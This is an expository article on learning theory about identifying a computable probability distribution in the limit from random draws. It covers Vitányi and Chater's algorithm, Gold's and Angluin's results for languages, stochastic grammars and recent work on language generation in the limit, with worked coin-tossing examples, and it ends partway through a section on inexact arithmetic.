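# Identifying a computable probability distribution in the limit: how it works and what it guarantees

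## What it means to learn a distribution in the limit

Identification in the limit is a standard of success for learning from data that never stop arriving. A learner receives one observation at a time and, after each, guesses the source of the data. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it again, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. Logicians first applied the standard in the 1960s, to questions about numbers and to languages. It also applies when the source is a probability distribution and the data are random draws from it.

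In the simplest case, someone tosses a coin forever, and it lands heads with a fixed probability p, its bias, which the learner does not know. The learner guesses p after every toss and may change its guess as often as it likes. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, ask whether some guessing procedure will eventually settle on the correct value and never change it. For a fair coin, this would mean guessing 1/2 after every toss from some point on.

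The gap between the number of heads and the number of tails can grow without limit even when the coin is fair. A gap of about 100 is ordinary after 10,000 tosses, as is a gap of about 1,000 after a million. A careless learner could take each such gap for a slight bias and keep changing its guess forever. Vitányi and Chater nevertheless prove that a learner can succeed with probability 1 if p belongs to a set of candidates that a program can list in a suitable way.

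### The terms

An outcome is a single possible observation, such as heads. Vitányi and Chater use natural numbers as outcomes, which can also represent words or sentences because all finite strings of letters can be listed and numbered. A distribution, or probability mass function, gives each outcome a probability so that the total is 1. A fair die gives 1/6 to each face. There may be infinitely many outcomes. For example, the number of tosses a fair coin needs to show its first head is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all follow the same distribution and none influences another. Repeated rolls of a die are i.i.d., but cards dealt from one pack are not, because each card changes what remains. When observations depend on earlier ones, a measure takes the place of the distribution.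 It assigns probabilities to infinite sequences by giving a probability to each finite beginning.

An event happens almost surely if it has probability 1. For example, a fair coin tossed forever will almost surely land heads at some point. An endless run of tails is possible, but its probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so that probability must be 0.

A distribution is computable if a single program, given any outcome and any permitted error, returns a fraction within that error of the outcome's probability. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2 has a computable distribution even though 1/√2 is irrational, because a program can calculate as many of its digits as needed. A coin's distribution is not computable if the nth binary digit of its probability of heads is 1 exactly when the nth computer program eventually halts. That probability is a definite number, but no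 program can compute it because no program can decide in general which programs halt.

An index is a program's number in a fixed list of all programs, and the learner uses it to name the program. Shafer (2021), in the Berkeley lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, similarly describes a learner of languages as guessing "language no. 17". A set is computably enumerable (c.e.) if a program can list its members one by one. The rational biases between 0 and 1 (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, ...) form a c.e. set. The programs that halt do too, since one can run all programs in parallel and print the number of each as it stops. The programs that never halt form a co-c.e. set, meaning that a program can list everything outside it. Enumerability matters because a learner that searches through candidates needs a way to generate them.

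### The definition

In Vitányi and Chater's formulation, an algorithm identifies f in the limit if it produces an infinite sequence of guesses f₁, f₂, … and fᵢ = f for all but finitely many i. In other words, there is a number N such that fₙ = f for every n from N onwards. For a coin of bias p the claim also carries a probability:

P(there is an N such that fₙ = p for all n ≥ N) = 1.

N depends on both the coin and the outcomes of the tosses. With the same coin, the same learner might settle at toss 40 in one run and at toss 40,000 in another.

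The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* distinguishes the number of errors, the number of mind changes, and the convergence time, which is the earliest point from which the guess stays the same. Suppose the true bias is 1/3 and the guesses are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, and then 1/3 forever. The learner makes four errors and changes its mind three times, and its convergence time is 6. Its fourth guess is correct, but it has not yet converged because its next guess is different. Identification in the limit guarantees that all three quantities are finite but sets no upper bound on any of them.

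The definition is trivial to satisfy for a single distribution. For example, a learner that always prints 1/2 identifies the fair coin. Results in this field therefore concern one learner that must identify whichever distribution in a set is producing the data.

### Two stronger demands

E. Mark Gold contrasted success in the limit with two stricter standards in his 1967 article on languages. Under fixed-time identification, the learner must be right by a time chosen before any data arrive. Under finite identification, the learner must announce a correct answer after finitely many observations, but it can choose when to do so.

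A box that prints 0s and 1s by an unknown rule shows how much these standards differ. If the only possible rules are "all 0s" and "all 1s", the learner knows the rule after one observation and meets the fixed-time standard. If the box instead prints some number of 0s and then 1s for ever, the learner can wait for the first 1, count the 0s before it and announce the rule. It will always be right, but no deadline chosen in advance is safe, because the run of 0s may outlast it. If the box might also print 0s for ever, the learner can guess "0s for ever" until a 1 appears and then switch to the rule that fits. It changes its mind at most once and ends on the right answer in every case. But if the box does print only 0s, the learner can never safely announce this, because the 0s seen so far would also fit a rule that prints 1s later.

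Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, reduce that last situation to two possible worlds. An observer eventually sees both p and q in the first world, but only q in the second. A learner that assumes it is in the second world until it sees p identifies either world in the limit. It cannot finitely identify the second, because everything observable there is also observable in the first. The paper also restates that, in general, finite identification is possible exactly when each candidate has some finite set of observations that fits no other candidate. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* calls the same standard finite learning, in which a machine makes a single conjecture that must be correct.

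Any coin that can land both ways can produce any finite sequence of tosses. Three heads in four tosses, for example, can come from a coin of bias 1/2 or one of bias 1/3. A learner choosing between even two such coins can therefore never be certain which one it is observing.

Random data also make wrong guesses harder to rule out. In a game from Shafer's notes, a teacher has a set of whole numbers in mind and names members of it. After hearing 6, 18 and 60, the learner guesses the multiples of 6. The teacher then names 14, which refutes that guess, and the learner switches to the even numbers. The teacher never confirms a guess, but a single example can refute one. In contrast, no single toss can refute the guess that a coin has a bias of 1/3. A learner of distributions therefore has to drop wrong guesses as evidence against them accumulates, and its rule for doing so must be lenient enough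 that chance fluctuations make it drop the correct guess only finitely often.

Vitányi and Chater compare the result to asking for directions and hearing "at the last intersection turn right", without knowing which intersection is the last. The direction is correct, but nothing at an intersection shows whether another follows. Similarly, when the learner changes its guess from 1/2 to 1/3 for good, the change looks like all the earlier ones, and only the absence of later changes distinguishes it. Unlike a traveller who turns too early and ends up on the wrong road, a learner that has stayed too long on a wrong guess keeps receiving data and can still correct it.

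### Estimation and identification

Statistics has a familiar answer to the problem of the coin, which is to count the heads and divide by the number of tosses. By the strong law of large numbers, the observed frequency converges to p almost surely. The same method works for any distribution over a countable set of outcomes: after n draws, give each outcome a the probability

pₙ(a) = (number of times a has occurred) / n.

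As Vitányi and Chater note, these estimates approach the true distribution whether or not it is computable. No method of identification can work in both cases.

The estimates get arbitrarily close to the coin's true bias but never settle on it. If the coin is fair, the frequency of heads cannot be exactly 1/2 after an odd number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses it is exactly 1/2 with a probability of about 0.8%, and the next toss then moves it away again. If the bias is 1/√2, the frequency never equals it, since 1/√2 is irrational, while every frequency is a ratio of whole numbers. A learner that reports frequencies therefore fails the definition, because its guesses never become constant.

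The two methods also differ in what they produce. Vitányi and Chater point out that the list of frequencies usually takes more and more space to write down as the data grow, and that the estimate uses the entire infinite sequence. Identification ends with one finite program, which the learner reaches after a finite but unknown amount of data. That program gives the exact probability of every outcome, including those that have not yet occurred.

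Rounding the observed frequency to the nearest simple fraction is not enough to identify a coin's bias exactly, because infinitely many rational numbers lie within any margin of that frequency. The learner also needs an order of preference among the candidates. A numbered list supplies this order, and with it the learner can succeed. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, observe that Vitányi and Chater's theorem yields a single learner for all coins with a rational bias.

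### Why the targets are countable

A learner that must name the exact distribution can succeed only if that distribution is computable. Each guess is a finite program, and all finite programs can be put in one numbered list, so there are only countably many possible guesses. The possible biases of a coin fill the interval from 0 to 1, which is uncountable. A bias picked uniformly at random from that interval is, with probability 1, a number that no program computes. No learner can identify such a coin, however many tosses it observes, because none of its possible guesses is correct. Barmpalias and Stephan (2017), in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit*, likewise restrict the targets to computable distributions, and liken this to the restriction to "feasible" distributions in computational learning theory.

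Vitányi and Chater defend the restriction on three grounds. Some theorists hold that all physical processes are computable. Most cognitive scientists assume that the brain can represent only computable processes. And every existing model of learning in psychology, statistics and machine learning is computable. The first ground, if true, would make the restriction harmless, but it is a conjecture about physics. The other two concern the learner and leave open what the world is like. A real coin's bias, for example, depends on its shape and how it is tossed, and facts about the learner give no reason to expect that bias to be a computable number. They do support the narrower but sound point that a learner cannot exactly name a distribution it cannot represent, by this method or any other.

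Countability is also not enough. The computable distributions are countable, but Vitányi and Chater prove that no program can list all of them and nothing else, so their theorem covers only subsets that are c.e. or co-c.e.

### Why the learner names a distribution and not its program

Every computable distribution has infinitely many programs, because a program can always be lengthened with steps that do nothing or rewritten to compute the same probabilities in a different way. Each possible observation has the same probability under all of these programs, so no data could reveal which one the source is running. The learner's task is therefore to find the distribution, and any program for it is a correct answer. Vitányi and Chater accept that the difference between programs may matter for other purposes. A linguist, for example, may care which of several equivalent grammars the brain uses,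 but observed sentences alone cannot settle that question.

This kind of ambiguity differs from an ordinary shortage of data. Bienvenu and colleagues use the example of the opening binary digits of π, 1100100100001111110110101010001, which are also the opening digits of 47627751/15160384. The two expansions must differ at some later digit because π is irrational, so a learner that keeps reading will find out which hypothesis is right. But two programs that both compute π agree on every digit, so more data cannot distinguish them.

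Definitions differ on whether a learner may keep changing programs once it has the right distribution. For example, it might print "1/3", then "2/6", then "3/9", and continue with new ways of writing the same number. Bienvenu and colleagues call this behaviourally correct (BC) success, and they call it explanatory (EX) success when the learner settles on one correct index. Identification in the limit, in the strict sense, means EX success. Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965) already used this stricter version, in which all guesses after some finite point must be correct and identical.

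### Where the idea came from

Gold's article appeared in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, directly before one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam on much the same idea. An ordinary decision procedure for a yes-or-no question computes, gives an answer and stops. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) let the procedure change its answer any finite number of times, and dropped the requirement that anyone be able to tell whether its latest answer was final.

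A trial-and-error procedure can settle questions that no ordinary procedure can, such as whether a given program halts. It answers "no" at once, runs the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right. Putnam proved that the questions open to such procedures are exactly those that an ordinary procedure could settle with an oracle for the halting problem, an imagined source of correct answers about which programs halt. He called the method "empirical". Someone who always assumes that the latest answer is correct will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, without ever being sure of it. New York University had issued Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's* (1961) as a research report several years earlier.

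Putnam's procedure has its whole input from the start and needs time only to compute, whereas the observer of a coin must wait for data. Gold's work leads more directly to the observer's situation. According to Schubert's *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, Gold regarded identification in the limit as a model of inductive thought, in which the learner works out what is inside a black box from its behaviour. He applied the idea to languages in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and his 1967 article made that application famous. In it, the data are sentences of an unknown language, which can come in any order, and no probabilities govern which sentence comes next.

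## Gold's theorem for languages and what random sampling changes

In Gold's 1967 model, a language is a set of strings over a fixed finite alphabet, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the binary numerals for the even numbers. The learner is given a class of candidate languages, one of which is the target, and after each example it names a candidate, usually by giving a grammar or a program. The learner identifies the class if it identifies every candidate in the limit, regardless of the order in which the examples arrive.

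Gold considered two sources of examples, texts and informants. A text is an infinite sequence that contains every string of the target language at least once and no other strings. It may repeat strings any number of times. It also need not be computable, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. An informant is a sequence of all strings over the alphabet, each labeled as a member or a non-member of the target language.

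With an informant, Gold's learner puts the candidates in a list and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target differs from it on some string, and the learner drops that candidate for good once the informant labels the string. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there. The method requires only a program that can decide whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

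On a text, the same method gets stuck on candidates that are too large. If the target is the even numbers and the learner guesses all whole numbers, every example it sees will fit the guess. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, notes that an informant is enough to identify even the context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, but a text is not enough even for the regular languages, which a machine with fixed memory can recognise.

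### A text that defeats every learner

The class of all finite languages is easy to identify from text. The learner guesses the set of strings it has seen so far, and once every string in the target language has appeared, that guess is correct and never changes. But if the class also contains even one infinite language, no learner can identify every language in the class.

To prove this, let L = {w₁, w₂, w₃, …} be the infinite language, and suppose some learner identifies L and every finite language. The following procedure builds a text on which the learner fails.

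1. Show w₁ over and over. If this went on for ever, the sequence would be a text for {w₁}, so the learner must at some point guess {w₁}. Stop when it does.
2. Show w₂ over and over. If this went on for ever, the whole sequence would be a text for {w₁, w₂}, so the learner must at some point guess {w₁, w₂}. Stop when it does.
3. Carry on with w₃, w₄ and so on, each time waiting until the learner guesses the finite set of strings shown so far.

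Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so the sequence contains every string of L and nothing else, which makes it a text for L. But the learner guesses a finite language at the end of each stage, so it is wrong infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies L.

The proof doesn't assume that the learner is a program, so it also applies to a learner with unlimited computing power. The learner fails because it lacks information. It would still fail if it were allowed to keep switching between different names for the same language, because its guesses in the proof name the wrong language infinitely often.

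No learner can identify the class of regular languages from text, because it includes every finite language and many infinite ones. The same is true of the larger class of context-free languages. This result is often cited in the debate over how children learn to speak, which Johnson (2004) examines.

The argument also works when every language is infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a version in which every candidate is an infinite arithmetic progression of integers, running either upwards from a starting point or in both directions. The text lists −1, 0, 1 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up". It then lists −2 and continues upwards from where it stopped until the learner guesses "all integers from −2 up", and so on. Continued forever, the text lists every integer, and the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

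### Angluin's tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can identify a class of languages from text if and only if every language in the class has a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. For the learner to be computable, there must also be a program that, given a language's index, lists the members of a tell-tale for that language.

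Tell-tales keep the learner from guessing too large a language too early. The learner guesses the first candidate on its list that contains all the examples so far and whose whole tell-tale has already appeared. If a candidate lacks some string of the target, the learner rules it out when that string eventually appears. If a candidate contains the target and more, its tell-tale can never appear in full. Otherwise the target would contain the tell-tale and be a proper subset of the candidate, which the definition forbids.

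The sets of positive multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on form a class that meets the condition. The single number k is a tell-tale for the multiples of k, since any set in the class that contains k also contains every multiple of k. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which gives the same guesses as in Shafer's game. Each positive number also belongs to only finitely many languages in this class. Angluin called this property finite thickness and proved it sufficient for identification. Lange and colleagues note that it is not necessary, since the class of finite languages can be identified but lacks it.

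*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives an example of a class that cannot be identified from positive examples alone. It consists of the set of all integers, ℤ, and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. Any finite set T of integers omits some integer i, so ℤ without i contains T and is a proper subset of ℤ. ℤ therefore has no tell-tale. Even after seeing a million integers, a learner cannot tell whether a missing one will appear later or is not in the set. With an informant, the learner can guess ℤ until it sees an integer labelled as a non-member, then guess ℤ without that integer.

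### When the strings come at random

Gold's proof depends on a text designed to mislead one particular learner, and a source not designed to mislead might never produce it. Gold found that restricting the text can help the learner greatly. If a primitive recursive program (one that uses only loops of predetermined length) generates the text, the learner can search a list of such programs for the first that reproduces the sequence so far, and guess the language that program generates. Horning reports that Gold proved this kind of text more powerful than any of the informants Gold considered.

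Another natural restriction is random sampling, in which the learner sees independent draws from an unknown distribution that gives every string in the target language a positive probability and every other string probability 0. Angluin studied this set-up in a 1988 technical report, and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) also use it in *On the Limits of Language Generation*.

Such draws almost surely form a text. A string of probability p > 0 is missing from the first n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the probability that it never appears is 0. Because there are only countably many strings, the probability that at least one such string never appears is also 0. So a learner that succeeds on every text also succeeds almost surely on random draws.

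Random draws do not make more classes learnable if the distribution can be anything. Kapur and Bilardi, in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, consider families for which one program can decide membership in every language. They prove that the families learnable with probability greater than 1/2, whatever the distribution over the target, are exactly those learnable from all texts, so letting the learner fail almost half the time does not help. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, also state that Angluin's condition determines which classes are learnable, both from all texts and from random draws.

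Applying Gold's construction to the distribution instead of the text shows why. Suppose the class again contains the finite languages and L = {w₁, w₂, …}, and a learner succeeds almost surely on every distribution. If every draw is w₁, the learner guesses {w₁} with probability at least 99% after some number n₁ of draws. Next, we move so little probability from w₁ to w₂ that w₂ will probably not appear in the first n₁ draws. The target is now {w₁, w₂}, so the learner guesses {w₁, w₂} with probability at least 99% after some larger number n₂ of draws. We then move a much smaller amount of probability to w₃, and continue in the same way.

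If the slivers shrink fast enough, there is less than a 1% chance that any string after wₖ appears in the first nₖ draws. The limiting distribution gives every string in L positive probability. For each k, the learner's guess after nₖ draws from this distribution is the finite language {w₁, …, wₖ} with probability at least 98%. The learner is therefore wrong infinitely often with probability at least 98%.

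### What a known distribution adds

In that construction, the later strings are so rare that the learner can infer nothing from their absence. Their absence is informative if the learner knows how rare they can be. Suppose the candidates are again ℤ and the sets that leave out one integer, and the learner knows that if the target is ℤ, each draw is 7 with probability 1%. After 1,000 draws without a 7, it can calculate that ℤ would have produced such a run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, which is strong evidence that 7 is not in the language. If 7 could have any positive probability, including one in a trillion, the same 1,000 draws would be almost no evidence.

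*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) generalizes this. Its learner identifies, with probability 1, any family of languages that a program can list and decide, if another program can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. The family need not meet Angluin's condition.

A learner can use such bounds to decide which candidates to reject. If a candidate is the target and gives its j-th string a probability of at least b, the chance that this string is missing after n draws is at most (1 − b)ⁿ. After n draws, the learner rejects a candidate if some drawn string lies outside it, or if, for some j ≤ n, its j-th string is missing although (1 − b)ⁿ is below 1/(2ʲn²). The learner then guesses the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

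- The target survives at all but finitely many steps. The chance of rejecting it after n draws is at most the sum of 1/(2ʲn²) over all j, which is 1/n². The numbers 1/n² have a finite sum, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, events whose probabilities have a finite sum almost surely occur only finitely often.
- A candidate that lacks some string of the target goes out for good when that string appears.
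- A candidate larger than the target contains a string that never appears. Since (1 − b)ⁿ shrinks exponentially, it eventually falls below 1/(2ʲn²) and stays there, and the learner rejects the candidate from then on.

Kapur and Bilardi mention a variant that does not need exact lower bounds. It applies when the probabilities of strings rise or fall steadily along a known ordering. If they fall, a string that stays missing while later, rarer strings keep appearing is probably not in the language.

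The learner does need some such knowledge, however, and this is easy to overlook. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, argues that more or less all linguistically interesting classes are identifiable with probability 1 if an ergodic process generates the sentences, and calls this "quite a weak assumption". A process is ergodic, roughly, if long-run frequencies converge to fixed probabilities. Independent draws are the simplest example, and by Kapur and Bilardi's theorem they do not help a learner that knows nothing about the distribution. Clark's conclusion also requires the learner to have a listed family of distributions, or at least bounds on them, to compare with the data.

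A learner that has only lower bounds on the strings' probabilities identifies the language but may not learn the exact probabilities. Vitányi and Chater's algorithm identifies the distribution itself, so it must also distinguish between sources that produce the same strings with different frequencies.

### Horning's stochastic grammars

Horning's thesis was an early success of this approach. A stochastic grammar attaches a probability to each choice among its rules and so gives every string a probability. Horning assumed a countable list of such grammars with known rule probabilities, and a prior probability for each. One of these grammars generates the data by independent draws. After each string, the learner guesses the grammar with the highest prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives the whole sample.

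One of Horning's examples has ten strings:

b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaba, bbaa, aabb.

The "universal" grammar generates all non-empty strings of a's and b's, so no sample of such strings can contradict it. A more complicated grammar generates only those with an even number of a's. Horning's prior gives simpler grammars higher probability, and the universal grammar starts out 2⁸ = 256 times as probable as the second. But the universal grammar divides its probability equally among four options for each letter, while the second has only three. The sample contains 32 letters, so it is (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as probable under the second grammar. Overall, the second grammar is about 40 times as probable as the universal one, because the universal grammar spreads its probability over too many strings.

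The list of grammars is infinite, but each guess requires only a finite search. The probability of a sample is never more than 1, so the product of a grammar's prior and the sample's probability under it can't exceed the prior. The learner can stop once every remaining grammar has a prior below the best product found so far.

Horning proved that for every ε > 0 there is a sample size beyond which the learner guesses anything other than the best grammar with probability less than ε. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that give every string the same probability as the source does, so the learner finds the distribution as well as the language. This result is slightly weaker than identification with probability 1, because it bounds the chance of error at each step separately. A learner that erred independently with probability 1/n at step n would satisfy the same kind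 of bound and still almost surely make infinitely many errors. The learner does not need the right prior, because Horning showed that any non-zero priors give the same limit and that bad ones only delay it. He regarded the independence of successive strings as the really strong assumption.

### Easier goals

Since 2024, several papers have studied Gold's setting with a learner that must produce something other than one correct name for the target. Their results concern which strings belong to the target language, and the learner does not have to find the strings' probabilities.

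Kleinberg and Mullainathan, motivated by large language models, require the learner to produce new strings instead of naming the language. A learner generates from the target in the limit if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. They prove that a single algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages and every text, provided it can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. It cannot check whether a string belongs to the unknown target.

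The class that fails Angluin's condition shows how this is possible. The learner uses a fixed order of the integers, such as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …, and always outputs an unseen integer other than the first unseen one in this order. If the target is ℤ, any integer is valid. If the target leaves out i, i eventually becomes the first unseen integer, and from then on the learner avoids it without having to decide whether i is missing from the target or just hasn't appeared yet.

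Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for a finite list of candidate languages, generation always succeeds after a number of distinct examples that is fixed in advance. Identification has no such bound, even for two languages. If one language contains all strings and the other contains only those of even length, a text for the first can begin with arbitrarily many even-length strings.

A learner that only has to generate unseen strings of the target may end up using only a small part of it. Kalavasis and colleagues also require the learner's possible outputs to eventually include every unseen string of the target and nothing outside the target. They prove that a large class of generators, including those that predict one token at a time, cannot do this for most collections of languages. It becomes possible for every countable collection if the learner also sees strings labelled as non-members.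 Memory matters much less for plain generation than for identification. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that sees only the current example and outputs an infinite set of strings. This learner still succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, as long as no example recurs infinitely often. A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail to identify the target in a collection of just three languages.

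Charikar and colleagues still aim to name the language, but allow k guesses at a time, at least one of which must be correct from some point on. They prove that this is possible exactly when the class is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with a single guess. For the class of ℤ and the sets that leave out one integer, two guesses are enough. One is always ℤ, and the other leaves out the first integer not yet seen. If the class also contains every set that leaves out two integers, three guesses are necessary and sufficient. For some countable classes, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

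Another approach is to give the learner more information. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues let the learner see the computation by which a machine accepts each string. This makes languages identifiable across the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks grammars by power from the regular languages up.

Mehrotra and colleagues instead add the constraint that the learner must be differentially private. This means that changing one example in the data can change the probability of any sequence of guesses by a factor of at most e^ε, for a chosen ε > 0. Under this constraint, generation remains possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, but identification from arbitrary texts fails if the class contains two languages that share infinitely many strings and one of them has only finitely many strings that the other lacks. For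 example, it fails for any class that contains both the language of all strings and the language of even-length strings.

Each example has only a limited influence on the learner's guess. A learner that can identify both languages must almost surely settle on the smaller one if it sees only even-length strings. An adversary can wait until the learner is very unlikely to guess the larger language and then insert one odd-length string, which can raise that probability by at most a factor of e^ε. By waiting longer before each further insertion, the adversary can eventually show every string while the learner keeps wrongly returning to the smaller language.

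Independent draws from a fixed distribution prevent this, because every string of the target recurs at a steady rate. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that private identification from such draws can succeed with probability 1 for exactly the classes that meet Angluin's condition. Random sampling thus removes the extra restriction that privacy imposes, but it does not make any class that fails Angluin's condition identifiable.

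## An algorithm that identifies a listed distribution from independent draws

Kapur and Bilardi's learner rejects languages using lower bounds on the probabilities of their strings. A learner with a list of complete distributions has more information, because each candidate specifies the probability of every outcome. Vitányi and Chater prove that such a list is enough for exact identification (Theorem 1).

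The theorem concerns a distribution p on a set of natural numbers. Suppose a program for p belongs to a c.e. or co-c.e. set of programs that all compute distributions. Then some algorithm almost surely identifies p in the limit from an infinite sequence of independent draws from p. The same algorithm works for every distribution computed by a program in the set.

### The algorithm

Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be the distributions on the list. After n draws, the learner takes three steps.

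1. It works out the observed frequency of each outcome.
2. It goes through the first n candidates and keeps qᵢ if, for every outcome a, qᵢ(a) differs from the observed frequency of a by less than √(ln n / n), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. It guesses the earliest candidate it has kept. If it has kept none, it guesses q₁.

The margin √(ln n / n) is about 0.21 after 100 draws, 0.030 after 10,000 and 0.0037 after a million. The learner tests every candidate again at each step, so a candidate that fails after 50 draws can pass after 51. Retesting is necessary because the true distribution will sometimes fail by bad luck.

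The learner guesses the first distribution on the list that it hasn't ruled out, even if a later one fits the data better. If it always chose the best fit, it would never settle on a coin's true bias when that bias is rational, because fractions further down the list would keep coming closer to the observed frequency.

### Why it works for a coin

For a coin, the learner only has to check the frequency of heads, because the frequency of tails is off by the same amount. Let fₙ be the frequency of heads after n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations, gives

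P(|fₙ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

If t is the margin √(ln n / n), then nt² = ln n, and the right-hand side is 2e^(−2 ln n) = 2/n². The probability that the true bias fails the test is therefore at most 0.0002 after 100 tosses and at most 0.000002 after 1,000.

The sum of 2/n² over all n is π²/3, or about 3.3, so the true bias fails at most that many times on average over the infinite run. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, it almost surely fails only finitely often.

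A wrong candidate q differs from p by some amount δ. Once the margin is below δ/2, no frequency can be within the margin of both p and q, so q fails whenever p passes. Since p eventually passes every time, q eventually fails every time.

Let k be the first position on the list at which p appears. The k − 1 candidates before it are all wrong, and each fails at every step after some finite time. Once they have all stopped passing and p has failed for the last time, the learner guesses candidate k at every step. Infinitely many wrong candidates may come later on the list, and some of them will pass at any given step. After a million tosses of a fair coin, for example, a heads probability of 0.501 is still likely to pass, but the learner won't guess it if 1/2 comes earlier on the list and also passes.

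The margin has to shrink, or the learner could never rule out candidates close to the truth. But it must shrink more slowly than the usual margin of error in statistics. A 95% confidence interval misses the true bias about one time in 20 at any large sample size, so a learner that used one would never stop rejecting the truth from time to time. For a fair coin, Vitányi and Chater's margin grows from 4.3 standard errors after 100 tosses to 7.4 after a million. Instead of Hoeffding's inequality, they use a similar bound from a textbook proof of the strong law of large numbers.

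Bienvenu and colleagues restate the theorem for coins in a slightly stronger form, which guarantees success on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness for the coin. Together, these sequences have probability 1. The argument above supports the stronger form because such a test can detect that the true bias fails infinitely often.

### A coin of bias 1/3

Suppose the list is 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, … and the true bias is 1/3. Only 1/2 comes before 1/3 on the list, and the two differ by 1/6. If the observed frequency is exactly 1/3, the algorithm rejects 1/2 as soon as the margin is no more than 1/6, or about 0.1667. The margin falls from 0.1669 after 188 tosses to 0.1665 after 189, so the guess changes to 1/3 at toss 189, with 63 heads.

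The table compares this run with one that has a few more heads than expected.

| Run | Tosses | Heads | Frequency | Distance from 1/2 | Margin | Guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency at 1/3 | 99 | 33 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 | 0.2154 | 1/2 |
| | 189 | 63 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 | 0.1665 | 1/3 |
| | 300 | 100 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 | 0.1379 | 1/3 |
| Extra heads | 189 | 70 | 0.3704 | 0.1296 | 0.1665 | 1/2 |
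| | 250 | 91 | 0.3640 | 0.1360 | 0.1486 | 1/2 |
| | 300 | 108 | 0.3600 | 0.1400 | 0.1379 | 1/3 |

The second run is only about one standard deviation above expectation, but the algorithm still guesses 1/2 after 250 tosses. Such delays are common. The candidate 1/2 still passes at toss 189 in a little under half of runs, at toss 300 in about 15%, and at toss 500 in fewer than 1%.

The guess can also move back. In the first run, if toss 190 is a head, the count is 64 heads in 190 tosses, which is close enough to 1/2 for that candidate to pass again. Such reversals can recur, but from toss 994 onwards the margin is less than 1/12, half the distance between 1/3 and 1/2, so 1/2 can pass only if 1/3 fails.

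The learner can make several wrong guesses before it reaches a target further down the list. If the true bias is 2/5 and the frequency stays close to it, the learner guesses 1/2 until about toss 648, then 1/3 until about toss 1,670, and then 2/5. It takes longer to reject 1/3 because 1/3 is only 1/15 away from 2/5.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The second step requires checking every outcome, and there may be infinitely many. Vitányi and Chater reduce this to a finite check. For each candidate, the learner checks the outcomes that have already occurred, then enough of the others, in order, that the remaining outcomes have a total probability below 1/√n under the candidate. Each remaining outcome has an observed frequency of 0 and a probability below 1/√n. The difference is within the margin whenever n is at least 3, so the outcome would have passed anyway.

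For example, suppose each draw is the number of tosses a fair coin needs to show its first head. After 10,000 draws, 1/√n is 0.01. Outcomes above 7 have a total probability of 1/128, which is less than 0.01, so the learner needs to check only the numbers from 1 to 7 and any larger ones that have occurred.

Vitányi and Chater show that the true distribution fails only finitely often on each outcome. If there are infinitely many outcomes, however, one outcome or another could still cause a failure at every step. Their proof does not address this further difficulty, but counting common and rare outcomes separately resolves it.

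- **Common outcomes.** At most n^(3/4) outcomes can have a probability above 1/n^(3/4). Each causes a failure with a probability of at most 2/n², so the chance that any of them does is at most 2/n^(5/4), and these numbers also have a finite sum.
- **Rare outcomes.** Any other outcome has an expected count of at most n^(1/4), but would have to occur at least √(n ln n) times to cause a failure. After 10,000 draws, this means an outcome expected at most ten times turning up at least 304 times. The chance of this is so small that it has a finite sum even over all rare outcomes and all n.

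### Inexact arithmetic

A program for a distribution gives each probability only to within a chosen error, so exact comparison is impossible in some cases. Suppose a coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and a candidate's bias is exactly 1/2 + √(ln 100 / 100), or about 0.7146. The distance between the observed frequency of heads and the candidate's bias then equals the margin. A learner that computed both numbers to more and more digits until they differed would never stop.

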